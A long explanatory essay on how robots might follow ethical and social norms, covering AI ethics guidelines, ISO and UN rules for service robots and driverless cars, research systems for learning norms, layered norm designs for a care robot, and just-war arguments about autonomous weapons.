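### Shared words with different meanings

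Companies, governments and professional bodies have also published ethical guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019).

| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in every document. The guidelines also differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were poorly represented, so even the common vocabulary may be less international than it looks.

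Designers of the care robot could interpret these words in very different ways. One might make it transparent by adding a light that shows when the camera is on. Another might publish its rules for reporting a missed dose. A third might have it share all its information with the daughter. All three could cite the principle of transparency, but the third robot would violate the father's privacy, which is also on the list.

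*Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), a later comparison by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 guidelines and found 17 recurring principles, with transparency again the most common. The larger sample is better evidence that institutions share a vocabulary, but it does little to show that they would give a robot the same instructions.

### A standard for robots that touch people

Engineers have reached a much more precise agreement about physical safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 13482 for personal-care robots in 2014. The standard covered robots that fetch things, robots that people wear to help them move, and robots that carry people.

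ISO has been revising the standard for several years. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the title to service robots, drops the clauses on carrying people, and adds clauses on cyber security, data protection and robots that use lifts. It does not cover industrial or medical uses. In June 2026 the revision was still a final draft awaiting approval, according to ISO.

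The draft covers hazards such as batteries, sharp edges, noise, falls and collisions. For most of them, it sets out how to remove the danger through design, what safeguards to add, what to explain to users and how to verify the result. An inspector can measure how hard a robot's arm hits a dummy. The draft also specifies that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Delegates at the autonomous weapons talks could not agree on which of the two words to use.

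Following an ISO standard is voluntary, but it can have legal consequences. An annex to the draft links its clauses to the safety requirements in the EU's machinery regulation. If the EU formally recognises the standard, a manufacturer who follows it can use that as evidence of complying with the corresponding parts of the regulation.

The draft is most detailed on movement and contact, so a robot could pass every collision test and still tell the daughter about the pills. According to its table of contents, the clause on robot motion takes up about eight pages, while the clauses on autonomous decisions and actions and on cyber security and data privacy take up about one page each. There is also a short clause on mental stress.

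Some standards do address ethical matters. The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, gives designers guidance on assessing hazards such as deception and loss of privacy, while IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. Both are voluntary. Assessors can use them to judge how well a robot explains itself, but a designer still has to decide who should receive the explanations.

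Neither the ISO draft nor the UN vehicle regulations clearly cover delivery robots that cross streets. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a summary of the draft, states that the draft contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that collects official documents on vehicle rules, reports that UN expert groups reviewed the vehicle regulations and concluded that delivery robots might need their own category.

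### The road has a treaty

Among the things civilian robots do, driving comes closest to having the kind of internationally agreed rules that Arkin found in the law of armed conflict. Every country has a written traffic code, and treaties have made these codes similar enough for people to drive abroad with little preparation.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) has about 90 parties, which must keep their own traffic rules in substantial conformity with it. The United States and Japan have not joined it but belong to an older road convention from 1949. Many of the Vienna Convention's provisions are easy to program. For example, traffic must keep to the same side on all the roads in a state, and in countries that drive on the right, drivers at an unmarked junction give way to vehicles from the right. States could agree on such rules relatively easily because it hardly matters which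 side people drive on, as long as they all choose the same one.

The convention originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2022, an automated driving system satisfies this requirement if it complies with the applicable technical regulations and with the domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so a car that lawfully drives itself in one country may need a human driver in the next.

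### The UN rules of June 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two texts with matching technical requirements because its members belong to two different agreements.

One is a global technical regulation for autonomous cars under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties voted for it on 24 June, including China, the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Russia and the United States accepted these common rules in the same year that they resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Car manufacturers want to sell one design in many countries, but armies gain little from making their weapons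 similar to an enemy's.

The vote also committed countries to little, because the regulation does not automatically change anyone's law. Each party is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it, and a party that decides it can't do so sends a written explanation, according to a notice from the American road safety agency NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

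The other text is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It carries more legal weight but is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do. Parties that object, or give notice that they will not apply it at first, do not have to apply it.

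### What counts as good driving?

One requirement in the draft global regulation, as quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case instead of setting numerical performance limits. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also describe the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system was built for, and report safety problems after the car goes on sale.

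A regulator can check all this, though much of the work is assessing the manufacturer's reasoning. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This suits a machine that will meet situations nobody listed in advance, but two approval authorities could disagree about the same safety case.

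The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they had determined that level of driving, "accounting for national specificities" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Like the "reasonable military commander" in the law of armed conflict, this benchmark takes the place of a judgement that the drafters could not write down.

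The EU's approval rules for automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. In 2023 Romania had 81 road deaths per million people and Sweden had 22. If "comparable situations" means driving in the same country, a car could be safe enough for Romanian roads but too dangerous for Swedish ones with the same software.

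Experts debated even simple terms, such as whether "other road users" should include animals, as the organisation Sentient Futures had proposed. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a car should handle, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. Another rule forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. Because a car joining a motorway makes others adjust their speed, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that such normal interaction is allowed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

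Compliance with national traffic codes is easier to test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and judges a car's compliance by 398 criteria, using simulation, closed tracks and real roads. The method is based on the principle that an automated car must follow the same rules as human drivers in the country where it operates. No code could supply such criteria for a robot that keeps an elderly person company.

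### A ban on choosing victims

Germany has also codified an answer to the dilemma of whom a car should hit. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry and led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth rule forbids distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental condition, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

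The rule contradicts the views of visitors to the Moral Machine website, who strongly preferred to spare the young. The commission relied on the equal dignity of every person, a principle of the German constitution, and did not try to find out what most people wanted.

Germany included the ban in its law on autonomous driving in 2021, and the EU's approval rules of 2022 contain a similar one. A principle that began as one country's ethical advice became binding across the EU within five years. It probably helped that the rule is a prohibition, which a programmer can obey by leaving something out.

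The rule is slightly harder to check than it sounds, because a good car has to recognise children, who are more likely than adults to run into the road, and slow down near them. An inspector therefore cannot simply require the software to ignore age, but has to establish that the car uses age to predict how people will move and not to decide who gets hit. The rule also leaves one of the hardest questions partly open, since a car that swerves towards one person to save three reduces the number of injuries but arguably offsets one victim against the others.

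### Eye contact at the crossing

Many times an hour, a car in a city encounters people who may be about to cross the road. Under the Vienna Convention, drivers must approach a crossing without signals slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians who are using it or about to use it, and must stop for them if necessary. The convention does not define the signs that someone is "about to" cross, and a woman standing at the kerb may be waiting for a gap in the traffic, a friend or a bus.

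Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a glance, a nod or a wave. In a French field experiment, *A pedestrian's stare and drivers' stopping behavior* (2015), Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues found that more drivers stopped when a waiting pedestrian stared at them. Debargha Dey and Jacques Terken observed ordinary traffic for *Pedestrian Interaction with Vehicles* (2017) and concluded that eye contact plays only a minor role, because pedestrians mostly judge by how the vehicle moves. If they are right, a driverless car could communicate well enough by braking early and smoothly. It would still need to interpret the pedestrian's gestures, and a wave may mean "thank you", "stop" or "go ahead". The European Commission includes gesturing in its definition of the driving task but does not specify any gestures there.

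Habits at crossings also vary between countries with similar written rules. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé et al., 2017) reports that about 42 per cent of pedestrians observed at traffic lights in Strasbourg, France, crossed on red, compared with about 2 per cent in Nagoya, Japan. A car in Nagoya could pass a waiting crowd at a steady speed, but a careful driver in Strasbourg would expect somebody to step out. Vietnam and Germany have both joined the Vienna Convention, but pedestrians in Hanoi often walk slowly into a stream of motorbikes, relying on riders to steer around them. A car that braked sharply for each pedestrian there might cause more accidents than one that slowed a little and kept moving.

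Some driving customs contradict traffic law. In Pittsburgh, drivers going straight on often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green, although the law gives them priority. A car programmed only with the law would set off at once, into the path of a local driver who expected to go first. The car should at least anticipate the turn. It is less clear whether it should also yield, because in another city the driver behind would not expect it to wait.

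Regulators are also trying to create a new signalling convention for roads that people share with driverless cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party has considered a first draft of rules for lamps that show a vehicle is driving itself. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the proposed colour, turquoise. If governments agree on the lamp, pedestrians in countries that adopt it will know not to look for eye contact with a driver, but they will still have to work out whether the car will stop.

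## How can a robot follow norms that no treaty states?

When no treaty or traffic code covers a situation, a robot's designer has to find rules elsewhere. Researchers have used a profession's written guidance, derived principles from ethicists' judgements, given robots a description of the user's culture, trained machines to learn norms from data, and had machines follow rules written in ordinary language. All these methods have produced working software, but most of the tests have been small.

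### Rules from a therapy manual

When Arkin's laboratory adapted its military ethical governor for people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, it took the rules from therapy guides. The disease can leave a person's face blank whatever they feel, so carers may misread them. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a robot designed to step in when someone's dignity is at risk.

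Shim and Arkin also changed the form of the rules. The military governor only decides whether the robot may fire, so a list of constraints is enough. A mediator has to choose what to do, so they replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with a field for the response it triggers. The robot normally stays out of the conversation, and a broken rule prompts it to step in rather than blocking an action, as it would in the military governor.

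| Rule | What triggers the robot |
|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time |
| No foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, not counting sounds such as "uh-huh" |
| No withdrawing | The patient is silent for longer than a set time |
| Stay for the session | The patient is out of the seat for longer than a set time |
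| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a stored list of risks to the patient or carer |

Under five of the six rules, the robot monitors only the patient, although it is supposed to protect the dignity of both people. A carer could be contemptuous in a calm voice without triggering any of them. The rule about staying comes from guidance on therapy sessions, where a therapist has good reason to keep a patient engaged. At home, an adult may walk out of an argument, and a robot that called him back would be taking the carer's side. The rule about silence also suits Parkinson's patients badly, because the disease often weakens the voice. Shim and Arkin chose these rules partly because a robot could detect the behaviour, and they expected to add others.

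A gentler component is meant to act before a breach becomes serious enough for the governor to handle. Arkin told Weng that this component models the patient's shame and embarrassment and the carer's empathy, and uses body language to steer the conversation.

According to Shim, in *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the group evaluated the governor by filming a humanoid robot intervening in simulated sessions, showing the videos to people aged 60 or older, and asking them whether the robot had responded appropriately. The group then used the answers to improve the robot's rules. This method can show whether onlookers approve of an intervention, but not whether it helps a real patient and carer.

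Two related experiments tested whether a robot could do the job without making matters worse. Pettinati, Arkin and Shim (2016) analysed interviews in which 44 people answered personal questions in front of a robot that turned to look at each speaker, a motionless robot or a stuffed toy. They expected people to hold back in front of the attentive robot, but the depth of what people disclosed did not differ. This result is mildly encouraging, though the participants were not patients or carers.

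Pettinati and Arkin (2019) had less success getting software to recognise a strained relationship. They analysed recordings of 28 students, each of whom argued about guns on campus with a member of the research team posing as another student. Half the students had the senior role and half the junior role. The software, which was part of a later model and not the governor, used loudness, rhythm of speech and the direction of the student's head.

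| What the software looked for | Share of its alerts that were correct | Share of real cases it found |
|---|---|---|
| Junior partner withdrawing or lashing out | 42% | 38.5% |
| Senior partner being inattentive or aggressive | 51.6% | 21.1% |

Some students spoke loudly and fast because they were excited, while some hostile students spoke in a monotone. The two people who labelled the recordings agreed only moderately, so the software had to detect something that people also find hard to recognise. A robot with an excellent manual would still fail to recognise many of the situations the manual covers. The larger weakness of borrowing manuals from professions is that professions write them for their own work, and nobody has written one for situations such as a father and daughter having dinner.

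### A principle learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started from particular cases instead of a text. They asked ethicists what to do in each case and used machine learning to find a principle that fitted the answers.

The Andersons' early work concerned whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each option on the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The scores they allowed gave 18 possible versions of the dilemma. The program found a principle from the right answers to four of these, and that principle also gave the answers ethicists agreed on for the other 14.

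*Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in *Scientific American*, describes how they then applied the principle to a robot that reminds people to take medicine. The robot should override the patient's wishes if respecting them would fail to prevent harm or would seriously damage the patient's welfare. A doctor tells it how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine does, and how quickly the harm would occur or the benefit disappear. The scores change as the hours pass.

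Suppose the father with the care robot has refused his pills for two days, and the robot has to decide whether to tell his doctor. The scores in this example are invented.

| Duty | Blood-pressure pills: notify | Blood-pressure pills: stay quiet | Hay-fever pills: notify | Hay-fever pills: stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

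If the father refuses his blood-pressure pills, staying quiet would fail to prevent harm, so the robot notifies the doctor. If he refuses his hay-fever pills, he loses some benefit, but a score of −1 is not a serious loss, so the robot respects his refusal. If his doctor has told him to stop the blood-pressure pills until Friday, the doctor can set the expected harm to zero, and the robot stays quiet under the same principle. Using one principle is neater than adding an exception to a rule for each new case.

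The Andersons' later program, GenEth, does not fix the list of duties in advance. It compares two possible actions by subtracting one's score from the other's on each ethical feature, then uses the differences to decide which action is preferable. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that controlled a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, as it continually chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. This version can explain a choice by stating how the two options compared. The Andersons also put 28 multiple-choice questions from several domains to five ethicists, who gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent.

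The method depends on experts agreeing and on someone having listed the right features. The three duties in the table do not include honesty, so the scheme gives no weight to the daughter's direct question. Ethicists trained in one tradition may also agree on something that many patients reject. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 older people in Los Angeles whether doctors should tell a patient about a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. Eighty-seven per cent of European Americans said yes, but only 47 per cent of Korean Americans did. Korean Americans were also more likely to want the family to make decisions about treatment. A panel drawn from either group could have trained a consistent robot that many in the other group would have found cruel.

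### Starting from a culture, then asking

From 2017 to 2020, European and Japanese researchers ran CARESSES, a project that tried to adapt a robot's manners to the person it was talking to. Experts in transcultural nursing wrote guidelines for how the robot, a wheeled humanoid called Pepper, should behave with older people from different backgrounds.

Barbara Bruno and colleagues describe software with three layers of information in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (2019). The first layer contains general concepts, such as breakfast, prayer and greeting. The second records how likely these are to matter to people from a given culture, and the third records what the robot has learned about the individual user.

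This separation is meant to keep the robot from stereotyping. Suppose the cultural layer gives an 80 per cent chance that an Englishwoman drinks tea at breakfast. The robot uses that figure to choose a question, and asks whether she would like tea instead of simply bringing it. If she says that she can't stand it, her answer replaces the estimate. A network of probabilities then adjusts related guesses, so the robot might become less likely to mention tea in the afternoon. Culture affects what the robot asks first, and the person's answers should matter more and more after that.

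Some risk of stereotyping remains because people do not correct every wrong guess, especially if they are polite or tired. If the robot keeps asking a woman about cricket because her parents came from India, she may reasonably feel stereotyped.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (2022), by Chris Papadopoulos and colleagues, tested the system in care homes in England and Japan. One group of residents used a Pepper with the full cultural software, another used one with a more limited version, and a third received usual care without a robot. Those with robots had them for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Thirty-three people completed the trial.

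Emotional wellbeing changed more favourably among people with the full system than among those with usual care. The difference was statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers combined both robot groups. Loneliness improved slightly, but not significantly, and physical health did not change. Having a robot for company may therefore help, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of its cultural knowledge. That would require a clear difference between the two kinds of robot in a much larger trial. The residents also knew whether they had a robot, and the novelty alone could have cheered them up.

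The method's main weakness is the work needed to fill in the cultural layer. Experts have to decide what counts as a group, write the layer for every group the robot will meet, and revise it as habits change.

### Learning norms from evidence

A robot that could learn norms for itself would not need such tables. Malle suggested in his Robohub essay that it could learn as children do, from people's behaviour, reactions and instructions. Robots cannot spend years in a family before they start work, so he thought the only available option was to train them on films and television, with people helping to label what they see. But screenwriters prefer conflict, so such a robot would see many more murders than everyday exchanges such as conversations about tablets.

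*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), by Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Malle, describes a system that learns norms and tracks its uncertainty about them. It combines deontic logic with Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives each claim a range instead of a single probability. The range runs from the share of the evidence that supports the claim to the share that does not contradict it.

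Suppose that a robot asks ten residents of a care home whether it may start a conversation at breakfast. Six say yes, one says no and three have no idea. The range for "the robot may start a conversation" is

[0.6, 1 − 0.1] = [0.6, 0.9]

The width of the range, 0.3, measures ignorance. If six residents had said yes and four had said no, the range would be [0.6, 0.6]. Support would be the same, but it would now be clear that the residents disagree, and asking them the same question again wouldn't help.

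The researchers showed that their system could learn from human data which norms apply in which setting, and recognise when it had moved to a different setting. This addresses the dependence on context that makes everyday norms hard to write down. But a robot that learns what people approve of also learns their prejudices. We also cannot tell from a range built on ten residents' answers whether those ten represent the home.

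### A constitution for a robot

Language models have made it possible to give a robot rules in ordinary sentences. Engineers call a list of such rules a constitution. The model reads it along with a description or image of the scene, and judges whether a proposed action would break any of the rules. The list could include "Don't embarrass anyone in front of guests", which no programmer could write as a logical formula.

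*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes software that generates constitutions for robots from photographs of real places and hospital reports of injuries. The software generates scenarios in which a robot could cause harm in such settings, drafts rules to prevent that harm, and combines the rules into a constitution. The paper also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well models recognise undesirable behaviour.

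A process called auto-amending then revises the rules. The model generates a situation in which following a rule would give a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover it. For instance, "never hold a knife near a person" would stop a robot from cutting up food for someone with weak hands, so the model might change it to a rule about handling sharp objects in a way that cannot injure anyone. Amendment tended to make constitutions more general, whereas each repair to the hand-written rule about the father's pills made it more specific by adding another clause.

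With the best generated constitution, models agreed with human judgements on 84.3 per cent of the benchmark, more than with no constitution or one written by people. They still disagreed in about one case in six. The benchmark also deals mainly with dangers. A boiling pan at the edge of a stove is a hazard in both Stockholm and Manila, so a good score is little evidence that a robot would behave politely in either city. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) extended this work with generated videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe, to test whether models notice in time, but it also concerns physical harm.

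Unlike Arkin's formulas, rules in ordinary language depend on a model that can misread them or be persuaded to ignore them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which combines the two approaches. A language model that the user cannot address turns general safety rules into precise logical conditions for the robot's surroundings, and conventional software checks every plan against them. Under attack, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. The checking works much like the military governor's, except that nobody has to define "near" in advance for every building.

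Someone still has to choose what the constitution contains, and some AI developers have begun to ask the public. For *Collective Alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its rules for model behaviour. Most people agreed with most of the rules, and the company changed some of the others. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. The researchers then collected almost 200,000 comparisons between answers, in several languages, so that developers could train models on a wider range of preferences.

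These projects concern text on a screen. People who like a frank chatbot may not want a frank robot in the room when their relatives visit, so robot makers would need to repeat the projects with robots. A company would also have to decide how to combine the survey answers. It could follow the overall majority, make a separate version for each country, or let users choose.

### Moving the robot to Manila

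Because each method does some things well, designers can combine them in layers. A few fixed prohibitions apply everywhere. National law comes next, followed by local norms and the user's instructions, which may only settle what the higher layers leave open. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed a similar structure for international companies in *Ties That Bind* (1999). Communities may set their own norms within a "moral free space", as long as these do not violate a few fundamental principles. OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots are also layered, with some that nobody can override and defaults that a user may change.

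Suppose that the father moves from Stockholm to Manila to live near his daughter and takes the robot with him.

| Layer | Stockholm | Manila |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibitions | Do not injure him, lock him in or pretend to be a person | The same |
| National law | Health information is sensitive; adult children have no legal duty to support their parents | Health information is sensitive; close relatives must support each other, including with medical care |
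| Local norms | Use first names and speak plainly | Add "po", a Tagalog word of respect, when speaking to him; expect relatives to take part in decisions |
| His instructions | Do not tell my daughter about my pills | The same, unless he changes his mind |

Most of the move is easy. The robot downloads a new legal module, changes how it addresses him and keeps his personal settings. It should probably confirm the new forms of address with him, since a Swede may find them excessive.

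The daughter's phone call is harder. Under the Philippine Family Code, she may now have to help pay for her father's treatment, and her neighbours would expect her to know about it. But that duty doesn't give her a right to know whether he takes his medicine, so the law does not settle whether the robot should tell her. The local norm favours telling her, but her father has told the robot not to, so the designer has to decide which takes priority. CARESSES would put the person above the culture. That seems right here, because the information is about him, and giving both layers equal weight would make the robot betray his confidence just because he had moved.

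### The service lift

Local norms can also be unjust. In his Robohub essay, Malle mentions research by the roboticist AJung Moon on what a delivery robot should do when a person wants to use the same lift. Suppose a robot porter manages the lifts in a block of flats where residents expect domestic workers to use the service lift, as has long been common in Brazil. If the robot learns from what it observes, it will soon send cleaners to the service lift too.

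In São Paulo, the legal layer would prevent this, because a 1996 city law bans discrimination in access to lifts. In a city without such a law, the robot would follow the residents' norm unless a fixed prohibition stopped it. The designer could add "do not discriminate", but that phrase is as open to interpretation as "excessive". A broad reading would stop the robot from honouring a woman's request for a female carer to wash her, and a narrow reading might not cover the lift. The fixed layer can be small and precise only because it leaves out most of the cases people argue about.

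The conflict can also run the other way. More than 60 countries criminalise sex between people of the same sex. If a couple in one of them owned a care robot with a camera, the police could demand its recordings, and a robot bound by the law would have to hand them over. The manufacturer could add a fixed rule against this, but then the robot would break that country's law. The manufacturer would do better to avoid the problem, as far as possible, by having the robot delete its images within seconds, leaving nothing to hand over.

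### Who chooses the local norm?

Four parties could reasonably claim to set the norms in the lower layers. The state can ban rules such as the one about the service lift, but it cannot legislate for every home. The manufacturer chooses the defaults, which matter a great deal because many people never change them. When OpenAI asked the public for suggestions, the company still decided which ones to adopt.

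Malle argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. In a nursing home, however, the community includes residents, nurses, managers and visiting families, who want different things. Staff may want the robot to report everyone who gets up at night, while residents may want to get up in peace. A child who grows up with bad norms can also question them later, but most designers would not want a robot porter to do so.

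A robot's owner may not be the right person to set its norms, because a daughter, for example, may have bought the robot that lives with her father. In 21 focus groups with 123 participants, including older people, Jenkins and Draper (2015) asked who should have access to the information that a care robot collects, and whether people might use it to police carers. If the robot is an extension of the health service, it should share the information it collects with nurses and doctors. If it is the older person's companion, withholding information even from nurses and doctors may be legitimate. The father should know which role the robot has before he confides in it, because each role brings different norms.

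A sensible division would give each choice to the person it affects most. The father would decide who hears about his health, even if someone else paid for the robot. People who share a room would agree on how loudly the robot speaks there. The state would set limits to protect people who are not consulted, such as the cleaners, and the manufacturer would have to show users the robot's defaults instead of hiding them in a menu. If the father became too confused to choose, the law in many countries would give the decision to a guardian or someone with power of attorney, and the robot would need to know who that is.

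### When the robot cannot tell which norm applies

A robot that is unsure can often ask, but constant questions would soon drive people mad. A simple rule is to ask when

p × H > c

where p is the chance that the robot has misjudged the norm, H is the harm that the mistake would do and c is the cost of asking. Suppose that the chance of a mistake is 20 per cent and asking costs 1 unit of annoyance. If greeting a visitor too formally does 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.4, and the robot should just say hello. If revealing a secret does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 10, and it should ask first. These units are as arbitrary as the weights in Arkin's guilt calculation, but the comparison doesn't need to be precise when the stakes differ this much.

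Asking also works best before the robot interferes. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might check that he knows the risks and, if he does, leave him to smoke in peace from then on. Because their strain detector was unreliable, Pettinati and Arkin similarly concluded that early interventions should be positive and not assume that anyone is upset. The robot should wait for several signs of trouble before it draws attention to people's emotions.

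When the robot has nobody to ask, it should prefer the action that is easier to undo. If it doesn't tell the daughter about the pills today, it can still tell her tomorrow, but once it has told her, it cannot make her forget. In an emergency, waiting may do harm that cannot be undone. If the father is lying on the floor and doesn't respond, the robot should call for help, even though he once told it not to make a fuss.

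A robot can remove some uncertainty in advance by following a consistent policy instead of choosing each answer separately. If it talks freely about the father's health on good days and becomes evasive on bad ones, his daughter can infer from its evasiveness that he is having a bad day. She can't infer this if, from the first day, the robot has told every caller that he answers questions about his health himself, and then offered to fetch him.

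## Does agreement make a rule right?

A robot could learn exactly which norms its community shares, but some of those norms could still be bad, such as the one requiring cleaners to use the service lift. Arkin's fifth premise, that a machine acts ethically if it applies the law of armed conflict, has the same problem, because states can agree on a bad rule.

It is easy to confuse whether a rule is accepted, legitimate or correct. A rule is accepted if people follow it and expect others to. It is legitimate if whoever imposes it has the authority to do so, for example because voters elected them. It is correct if people really ought to do what it requires. In 1700 most governments accepted slavery and hardly any would have accepted a ban, even though slavery was wrong and a ban would have been correct. An elected council can legitimately set a speed limit that is too high, and the police may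 enforce it even if a lower limit would save lives.

Arkin's first premise is about acceptance, but his fifth depends on the law being correct, or at least correct enough that a machine obeying it does no serious wrong.

### Lawful killing in an unjust war

Suppose the attack on the bridge kills the five people in the houses next to it. Experts often disagree about proportionality, but suppose they all find this attack lawful. A survivor could accept their verdict and still believe the army had wronged her family. Governments sometimes act as if such a survivor had a point. The United States has paid the families of civilians killed in its attacks to express sympathy, without admitting legal liability.

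Whether an attack is wrong seems to depend partly on what the army is fighting for, but that is not part of the proportionality test. Destroying a bridge gives an invading army as much military advantage as it gives an army defending its own country.

Michael Walzer, whose principle of double intention Arkin used in the governor, defends this neutrality. He holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other because each side threatens the other, and that only their leaders are responsible for the war itself. McMahan (2004) rejects this view in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, first by considering a surprise attack on an army that has not mobilised and has no plans for war. The army's soldiers threaten nobody, so by Walzer's test they keep their right not to be attacked. If they count as a threat because they would fight back, so does every civilian who would do the same.

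McMahan then borrows Walzer's example of a bank robber who shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The guard was a threat to the robber, but the robber is still guilty of murder, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan thinks that an invading soldier who shoots a defender is in a similar position. Walzer answers that states conscript, pressure and deceive their soldiers, who are therefore not responsible for the war. McMahan replies that these are only excuses, which may free a soldier from blame but don't make the killing permissible.

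If McMahan is right, two drones with identical governors could fight on opposite sides of an invasion and obey every rule, yet almost all their attacks would differ morally. The defender's drone would kill people taking part in a wrongful invasion, while the invader's would kill people who had done nothing to deserve attack.

McMahan's argument also implies that the law sometimes forbids what morality allows. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala. McMahan thinks they were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out, so attacking them could in principle have been permissible if it would have prevented the coup. This is a problem even for the weaker version of premise 5, which says that a robot must at least obey the law. But McMahan adds that soldiers can hardly ever tell which civilians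 bear such responsibility and should therefore presume that civilians are innocent, so the problem is small in practice.

The usual reply is that both sides must be able to use the law. Nearly all soldiers believe their own cause is just, so if the law gave extra rights to the just side, both armies would claim them. McMahan accepts this and adds that nobody could give a whole defeated army fair trials, that the winners would be tempted to take revenge, and that soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would be less willing to surrender. He therefore treats the law of war as a set of conventions that everyone has a moral reason to keep because they reduce killing, and separates it from what he calls the "deep morality" of war. Walzer objects that soldiers won't respect limits merely because they are useful. McMahan's counterexample is poison gas, which he thinks armies avoid mainly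 because everyone would be worse off if the taboo broke down.

This is a good defence of the law, but it weakens premise 5, because it justifies the rules by what happens when both armies follow them rather than by whether each permitted killing is right. McMahan also expects soldiers to consider whether a war is just and to refuse to fight if they cannot be confident that it is. Arkin's governor can block an attack on a hospital, but it has no rule for refusing to take part in a war, and a government would be unlikely to install one. An army that replaced soldiers with such robots would lose some of the people who might have refused to fight.

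### Does a machine disrespect the people it kills?

McMahan's argument applies to all weapons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow looks for a wrong specific to autonomous weapons. He grants Arkin that robots might one day distinguish military targets very reliably in restricted settings, such as anti-submarine warfare, and asks whether there would still be something wrong with using them.

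He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. Nagel holds that even someone trying to kill an enemy must treat him as a person, with an attitude the enemy could recognise as directed at him. An attacker who checks whether a man is a civilian acknowledges that the man may have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have considered this particular man. If respect requires somebody to consider him, the attack is disrespectful even if he is a lawful target.

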